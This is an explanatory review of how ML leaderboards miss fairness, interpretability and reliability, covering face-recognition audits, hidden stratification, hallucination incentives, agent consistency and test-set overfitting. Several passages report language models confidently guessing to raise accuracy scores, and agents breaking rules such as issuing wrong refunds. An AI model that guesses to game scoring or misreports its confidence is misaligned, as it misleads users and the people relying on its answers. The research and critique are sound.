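| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. On a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, the same error rates per group would have produced overall error rates of 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM, less than half their rates on the new photographs.

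Some of the African parliaments had published poorer photographs than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and members' skin types varied widely. Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker women there and nobody else. They caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

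The study doesn't show that leaderboards caused the gap, because none of the companies had published benchmark scores for these products. But a company could have quoted the first column of the table as evidence that its program was ready for sale.

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions, and in August auditors tested the programs again on the same photographs. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error had also fallen by 6 to 8 points. The auditors also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women, respectively, but no lighter-skinned men. This suggests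 that publicity led the first three companies to improve, although nobody had measured earlier versions of the Amazon and Kairos programs.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with the auditors' 17%. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Success at this task didn't carry over to others. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020.

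### Groups that nobody recorded

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but a model may also fail a group that nobody has thought of. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call the presence of unrecognised groups in a dataset "hidden stratification".

Their most worrying example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, built using a public collection of 112,120 images. It was scored by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.87, in line with published results. But a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube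 that doctors insert to treat the condition.

The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Patients with drains accounted for 80% of these cases, so the score mostly reflected people whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, even though a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain, much as the skin cancer model learned to detect surgical ink.

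A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98% of all fractures, but only 90% of the subtle ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90% figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Because of uncertainty like this, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting margins of error for each subgroup. Not every gap between subgroups matters to patients. A model tested on bone X-rays did worst on worn joints, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say are rarely an important finding.

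The study tried three ways of finding such groups. A specialist can list subgroups in advance, but will leave out any that did not come to mind. A specialist can also search the errors for patterns, but may overlook a rare one. Finally, a program can sort the images into clusters. This worked for the collapsed lungs, where 84% of patients in the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% in the high-error cluster, but it didn't separate the groups usefully on the bone X-rays.

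Researchers are still working on this problem. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach is still to compare results by recorded attributes, which can't expose a weakness that comes from properties of the image that hospitals don't record. Missing records also limit the methods that train a model to do well on its worst group. These methods look for the model f that minimises

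max over groups g of error(f, g)

so the developer has to know the groups, or have some way of approximating them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for finding relevant groups when that information is incomplete.

Comparing one attribute at a time can mislead researchers even when their records are good. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested models on patches of breast X-rays and accounted for the relationships among race, age, breast density and type of finding. Race was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but the models were more likely to miss abnormalities that distorted the normal structure of the breast. If such distortions were more common in one racial group, a table of scores by race alone would have suggested the wrong cause.

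Unlike leaderboards, regulatory approval gives developers of medical AI a reason to look for these gaps. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes performance on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Skewed questions and labels

The questions in a benchmark can favour some groups too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi, which showed that an average over unevenly represented subject areas hides weaknesses in the smaller ones. Branford and Kraft expect the same to happen with demographic groups, which is likely because the arithmetic is the same. However, the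 analysis of the 20 benchmarks covers whom the questions are about rather than who asks them, so it is weaker evidence of how well a model serves the people who use it.

A test set's labels can do more damage than the questions it leaves out. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset for detecting abusive comments in which words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in comments labelled toxic. If the test set has the same pattern, a model that treats such a word as a sign of abuse can score higher than one that judges the whole comment. The higher-scoring model is then less fair, so choosing it does harm.

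### Interpretability without a metric

Researchers can measure error rates by group once they know the groups, but interpretability rarely has an agreed metric, which helps explain why it seldom appears on a leaderboard. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no general metric is possible, because what makes a decision easy to follow differs from field to field. A doctor can follow a risk score that adds up five facts about a patient, but would learn nothing from five pixels of an X-ray.

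For tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a fact such as age or income, Rudin often uses the size of the model as a measure. A program can then search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, a program called CORELS adds another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS used data on people in Broward County, Florida, to produce a model for predicting who would be arrested within two years. The complete model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

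Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. If people mistype 1% of the entries, a questionnaire that long has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin herself thinks people could follow it if its makers published it.

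She argues more broadly that on tables with meaningful columns, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. She says many researchers believe the opposite without evidence. When DARPA asked for proposals on explainable AI in 2016, it illustrated the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a graph that had no units and no data.

Rudin's counterexample is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with some records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the performance of the methods varied by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions much more by studying what the models were doing, which revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Benchmark scores can't reflect this advantage of interpretable models, because everyone has to use the same data.

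A leaderboard could more easily rank explanations that a second program produces for an opaque model, or "black box", by how often that program gives the same answer as the black box. Rudin objects that an explanation with 90% agreement is still wrong in a tenth of cases. The two programs can also reach the same answers in different ways. A black box might predict arrests from age and criminal record, and the explaining program might reproduce most of its answers from race, which is correlated with both in the available data. The explanation would then score well while giving a false account of how the model works.

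### The FICO competition

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that needed no separate explanation. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), an article she co-wrote, says the team "did not follow the rules".

Rudin's team built an additive model, which calculates a contribution for each fact about the borrower and adds the contributions up, so a loan officer can see how much each fact counted. According to Rudin, the organisers and judges had not expected anyone to be able to build an interpretable model for this task, but interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data. Her team's entry won the FICO Recognition Prize.

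Skeptric's personal blog post, *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin*, is more critical. It says that the interpretable entry did not win the competition, that such models don't generally appear in machine learning contests, and that most of the evidence comes from Rudin's own research. The sources may disagree about who won because they count different prizes. The complaint about the evidence is reasonable, since Rudin herself entered the FICO competition she describes. The absence of interpretable models from other contests is weaker evidence against them, because contests reward tiny differences in score. A model that finishes fortieth may be as useful to a bank as the winner, and Skeptric accepts that a simple model may be good enough to use.

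Rudin's case is much weaker for images and language. She acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in image recognition and that interpretability has no clear definition there. Her group has built neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, for example its head with a typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but harder to train.

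Naming birds is a far narrower task than handling the requests people make of a large language model, which can be about almost anything. Skeptric suggests that a neural network could pick out facts from a text and pass them to a simple model, which would make the decision. People could check that decision, but they would still have to trust the network that read the text.

### Many models with nearly the same score

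Rudin has a theory about why an accurate model can so often be simple. It concerns the "Rashomon set", named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose error is close to the best:

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε}

Here f* is the most accurate model and ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept. Limited data often isn't enough to single out one model. If a great many different models fit the data almost equally well, some of them are probably simple.

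Quite different methods often get similar scores on the same leaderboard, which supports Rudin's theory. Research on underspecification also shows that models with equal scores can differ in other ways. But Rudin doesn't claim to have proved that accurate simple models exist in most fields, and even where they do, they can be hard to find.

The same reasoning applies to fairness. The two models with scores of 96.1% and 96.0% belong to the same Rashomon set if ε is a tenth of a percentage point. A leaderboard puts the first one on top. A buyer who shortlists all models within half a point of the best and picks the one that does best on group B gives up 0.1 points of average accuracy and gains 36 points in group B. The buyer needs to know the groups to do this, and all the accurate models may do badly on group B if the training data have hardly any examples from it.

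Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

Picking the fairest model from a shortlist requires a definition of fairness, and the common definitions can conflict. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) cites theorems showing that in most real uses, such as predicting crime, a model can't have both equal error rates across groups and calibrated predictions. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, in each group, 80% of the people given a risk of 80% are later arrested.

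Suppose a program rates everyone's risk of arrest as either 80% or 20%, and both figures turn out to be right in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people, and the police later arrest 500 people in group A and 320 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 80% | 500 people, 400 arrests | 200 people, 160 arrests |
| Rated 20% | 500 people, 100 arrests | 800 people, 160 arrests |
| Rated 80% among those never arrested | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
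| Rated 20% among those arrested | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

A rating of 80% means the same risk in both groups. Yet among people who are never arrested, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get the high rating. The developer could change some ratings to make the error rates equal, but then the same rating would no longer mean the same risk in both groups. Having more models to choose from doesn't help, because with two ratings that each mean the same risk in both groups, the error rates match only if the police arrest both groups at the same rate or the ratings are never wrong.

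Users can also want opposite things. Wang and colleagues give the example of programs that describe photographs. Some blind users want the description to include a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to a program that guesses it. Averaging a score for guessing correctly with a score for not guessing would satisfy neither. Ranking models by the gap in accuracy between groups would place a model that gets 60% right in both groups above one that gets 98% and 96%. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up fairness leaderboards and report a suite of separate measurements.

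The conflict between calibration and equal error rates doesn't explain the gaps Buolamwini and Gebru found. That conflict arises when a model has to predict something uncertain that happens more often in one group than in another. Telling whether a photograph shows a man or a woman involves much less uncertainty, and Microsoft nearly closed its gap on that task while reducing its overall error.

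## Reliability under changed conditions, uncertainty and repeated runs

Even a sound test score only predicts how a model will do on new cases of the same kind, and buyers usually want to know more than that. A hospital wants a model that still works after it replaces its scanners, and someone who lets a program rebook flights wants it to get the booking right every time. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat such wider claims as inferences that need assumptions of their own, and write them as

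M(F) ∧ A → I

A leaderboard provides only M(F), the scores of a set of models F. Drawing a conclusion I from those scores also requires assumptions A. In a procedure taken from psychological testing, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, look for evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

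### Shortcuts

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives once deployed. It does the most damage when the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. The surgical ink and the chest drains were shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning. They add that related problems occur in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, so shortcuts may be common to all kinds of learners.

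Suppose developers want a network that tells cows from camels. In their photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and ground colour is easier to pick up than animal shape. A network that uses only ground colour gets 95% right in training and on the test set, because the test photographs come from the same collection. Then a farmer photographs her cows on a beach, and the network labels all of them camels. She could not have predicted this from the test score, since a network that recognises animals by their shape might also have scored 95%.

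*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites research by Beery and others in which networks gave the same object different labels in different surroundings. Collecting more photographs from the same source doesn't help much, because if the cows in the original photographs stand on grass, the cows in the new ones will too. Researchers can also create shortcuts on purpose by adding an easily learned pattern to the training pictures. The resulting network performs very poorly on ordinary pictures.

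Language models can similarly depend on familiar wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording test questions lowered accuracy most in law and ethics, by 19.8 percentage points in each. It attributes the drop to models memorising test questions during training, though a general sensitivity to phrasing could also lower the scores. Either would be a problem for a client describing a legal dispute in her own words.

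### When accuracy carries over

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary accuracy is often a good guide to accuracy under new conditions, even though models can learn shortcuts. Models' accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with their accuracy on shifted data. This held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife pictures, and an artificial task of working out how an object is positioned. It also held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relationship was more precise than existing theory had predicted.

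Models can keep the same ranking on new data even when their accuracy changes, as in Hardt's comparison of image benchmarks. If three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on familiar data and 60%, 72% and 79% on shifted data, a buyer who picks the top one gets the best model in both conditions, and is wrong only to expect 95% accuracy on the shifted data. Models whose ranking holds may still rely on shortcuts, because models that learned from the same pictures may have picked up many of the same shortcuts and lose similar amounts of accuracy when the pictures change.

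Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures and for a collection of tissue images. The CIFAR-10 result fits the experiments on underspecification, in which ordinary scores were also a poor guide to performance on pixelated pictures. In a simple statistical model by Miller and colleagues, the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way features of the data vary together, which may explain the exceptions. Developers therefore have to test several models on a new kind of change before relying on the correlation. A hospital choosing a model for tissue samples has more reason to do this than a researcher counting wildlife.

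### Why guessing pays

Language models often produce a plausible falsehood when they lack the answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be inferred from text that doesn't mention it. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of facts like birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a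 fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to teach it this, because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Let p be the model's chance of being right. The expected score for answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

and the score for abstaining is 0. Answering therefore pays whenever p is above zero, even for a random birthday with a chance of 1 in 365. If each error costs L points, the expected score for answering becomes

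p − (1 − p) · L

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds t can therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%.

Take a test of 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
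|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Guessing adds 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the order reverses as soon as the penalty exceeds a third of a point.

Penalties for errors are an old idea. The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and C. K. Chow published an analysis in 1970 of how a recognition program should trade errors against refusals. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing to state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can use the size of the penalty to decide whether to guess or decline to answer. They also want to change the benchmarks that companies already quote, since the many tests that reward guessing easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

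### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to find out how common this scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

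Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But the ten include several that OpenAI and Google cite when they release models. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but it ranks models by accuracy. A model could score perfectly on the confidence measure by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence each time.

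OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Share of questions (%) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error it would score −51, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, answered too often for that penalty, since more of its answers were wrong than right.

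The comparison shows what an accuracy ranking rewards, but it doesn't show that such rankings made o4-mini guess, because the models are from different generations. OpenAI also released the cautious model despite its lower accuracy, so the incentive to guess can't have been irresistible. SimpleQA's makers wanted to avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a good model as one that gives many correct answers and few incorrect ones, and counts unattempted questions separately, but developers often quote only the accuracy.

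Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version published in *Nature*. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini 20.6%. When told that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's lead in the ordinary ranking apparently came from more guessing rather than more knowledge.

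They also tested whether accuracy discourages a simple remedy for hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with no mention of a penalty, the results in per cent were:

| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
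| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

(The error rates here are the differences between two rounded scores, so they may be a point out.)

The check reduced errors in every model, but every model would have dropped on an accuracy leaderboard. With the penalty stated in the question, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the procedure there, having the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining.

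### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

In the example with 100 questions, the model could tell the 60 answers it knew from the 40 it would have to guess. Suppose instead that it has a 70% chance on every question and can't tell which answers are wrong. If it abstains on 40 questions at random, it gets 42 of the other 60 right and 18 wrong. With a penalty of 1, that earns 24 points, compared with 40 for answering everything. With a penalty of 3, it should answer nothing.

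A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It has no discrimination, however, because it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A penalty for errors makes abstention useful only if the model has some discrimination.

According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), language models often lack metacognition. They make factual errors with high confidence, and programs that estimate truthfulness from a model's internal state generalise poorly to new material. Developers have trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct reply to OpenAI, argues that a language model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so saying "I don't know" is just a pattern of words from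 its training data. On this view, better benchmarks may reduce some hallucinations but can't remove the cause.

The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with experiments. For *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers repeated 1,000 questions with an added option to abstain. According to a review of this work in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a model's confidence predicted when it would abstain, and in one model it also caused the abstentions. The check with two answers is further evidence, because it removed two to four times as many wrong answers as right ones, while random abstention would have removed mostly right answers for Gemini 3 Pro. So models do have some information about their own errors. The weaker claim, that they lack this information for many facts, still stands, and a change of scoring would help least with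 those facts.

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. One that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be useless. Some researchers also raise a theoretical objection, arguing that hallucinations are unavoidable because no model of finite size can compute every function correctly. That limit may rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that declines to answer some.

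It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and that people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. This training could encourage guessing even without leaderboards. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate them by experiment. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the 2025 paper, called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title. The 2026 version added experiments, but these applied different scoring rules to finished models, so they don't show how a model would behave if its developers had chosen it by a different rule.

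### Models that face a penalty

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question gives some idea of whether incentives matter. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, the four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found even less adjustment. As the stated penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which was reasonable because the questions hadn't become harder. But the models also kept answering, and their scores became negative on Humanity's Last Exam and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores improved when the researchers discarded the answers with low stated confidence, so the models had reported useful information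 about their errors but hadn't used it to decide when to answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, leading models refused more questions as the penalty for errors grew, and they chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected reward in separate steps. In another, models responded more to being told to abstain when unsure than to the size of the penalty. One small model, Llama-3-8B, answered far fewer questions once it was explicitly told to say "I don't know".

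Training a model on a penalty tests the argument better than only mentioning one, and the results of such training are partly encouraging. Mohamadi and others trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models did better than a model whose low-confidence answers the researchers filtered out. A single model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the question stated responded only weakly. Wu and others found that training a model with the threshold in the question left its decisions insensitive to that threshold. Building a scoring rule into training can apparently change a model's behaviour, but it is harder to produce a model that adapts to any stated penalty, as the proposal requires.

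There is little sign so far that penalised benchmarks have changed the models people use. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 does include a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but models can now search the web and developers have other ways of reducing errors, so the decline can't be attributed to scoring. OpenAI's cautious model came out before the 2025 proposal, so it can't have been a response to it.

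### Once in eight tries or eight times in eight

A model can also give a right answer on Monday and a wrong one to the same question on Tuesday. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as changing a booking or editing a company's files. Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

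pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and

pass^k = pᵏ

is the chance of succeeding every time. For eight attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

An agent with a 90% success rate will fail at least once in eight independent attempts more often than not. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a suitable measure for a programmer who can run eight proposed repairs and keep the one that works. An airline whose agent deals with customers directly needs pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, because it can't ask a customer to keep trying until the agent handles a refund correctly.

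The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose another agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it still has a 90% chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. Its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person. An average from one run per task can't distinguish between the two agents.

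*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies three possible reasons why agents that operate a computer succeed on one run and fail on the next: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses each time. Clearer instructions would help only with the ambiguity.

### Agents from 2024 to 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how far reliability has kept up with accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest.

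Each agent attempted every task five times. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ the share of the five runs in which the agent completed task t. Five successes contribute 1, while four successes and one failure contribute only 0.36. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

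Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. They chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and new data formats, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded.

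Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination mostly improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, then, an agent's stated confidence had become a better guide to its average success but not to which tasks it had failed. Critics of the hallucination argument describe this same weakness.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a full score for consistency, so a weak model can score highly by failing the same tasks every time.

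Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They leave out safety, which here means how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. Recent models broke far fewer rules, so including safety would probably have made the trend look better. The researchers have a good reason to leave it out, because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, that other software around the models might produce different results, and that a language model judged the rule violations.

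Greater ability can make an agent more reliable. If its success rate on each task rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of eight successes in a row more than doubles, from 43% to 92%. But the average score can also rise because the agent now sometimes completes tasks that it used to fail every time, which makes it less predictable.

How much unreliability matters depends on whether anyone checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the code they write. If an agent issues refunds without review, each mistake becomes a wrong payment. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for all the models.

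## Whether competition makes the scores themselves unreliable

A leaderboard that leaves out fairness and reliability may also be wrong about accuracy, according to some critics. If thousands of people try to beat the same score on the same test set, their models may come to suit those particular questions and do no better on new ones. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set. To prevent it, the textbook rule that Hardt describes is to score only the finished model, and only once.

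### The best of a hundred variants

Suppose a team builds 100 variants of a model, each of which would get exactly 75% right on an endless supply of fresh questions. The team scores them all on a test set of 10,000. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 · 0.25 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 1.1 points. The team can then publish a score of 76.1% for a model that is no better than the other 99. A company that privately tries many versions on a board ranked by users' votes, and publishes only the best, benefits from luck in the same way.

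Real variants don't make their mistakes independently, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the others. A question that two models both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect which one scores higher. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

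For two models with 75% accuracy, independent mistakes would leave 37.5% of the questions to separate them. At the similarity that Mania and colleagues found, only 15% of the questions do. The lead that comes from luck shrinks with the square root of that share:

1.1 · √(15 / 37.5) ≈ 0.7 points

Variants of a single design probably agree more often than that. If they agreed on 95% of the questions, the lead due to luck would be about 0.4 points. The test set may still be a little easier or harder than average, but that shifts all the scores together and doesn't change the ranking.

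Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers can reliably evaluate on one test set. Under standard theory, they could test about 257,000 models of average accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that limit about fourfold. However, the calculation assumes that researchers don't use earlier test scores to design later models, which they routinely do.

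### Learning from the scores

Each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. With k models and a test set of n questions, the largest error in the scores grows roughly like √(log k / n) if researchers choose all the models in advance. If they use earlier scores to choose each new model, the error can grow like √(k / n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 in the first case and can multiply it by 10 in the second.

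In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tested the worst case by simulating a contest with 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public ranking. The simulated cheat knew nothing about the subject and used only random guesses and the scores they received. Under Kaggle's scoring system, its final entry appeared to do much better than chance on the 4,000 public questions but did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

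The Ladder is their remedy. The organiser chooses a step size η and compares each new submission with the best error shown so far. If

new error < best error shown − η

the organiser publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the competitor just sees the old figure again. With a step of one percentage point, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Error on the test set (%) | Error shown (%) |
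|---|---|---|
| First | 25.3 | 25 |
| Second | 24.6 | 25 |
| Third | 23.8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 23.1 | 24 |
| Fifth | 22.7 | 23 |

The competitor learns only that the second submission wasn't a clear improvement. The figure shown can fall at most about 100 times in steps of one point, however many entries the competitor sends, which limits how much anyone can learn from it.

Blum and Hardt prove that the best error shown stays close to the truth whatever strategy a competitor uses. With high probability it is off by no more than a constant times

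(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

which hardly grows as submissions pile up. The guarantee is loose, though. For 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to 0.16, or 16 percentage points, before anyone multiplies it by the constant. An organiser who wants to know whether to use the Ladder learns more from the experiments. In the simulated contest, the cheat gained only about as much as the luckiest of many random guesses would.

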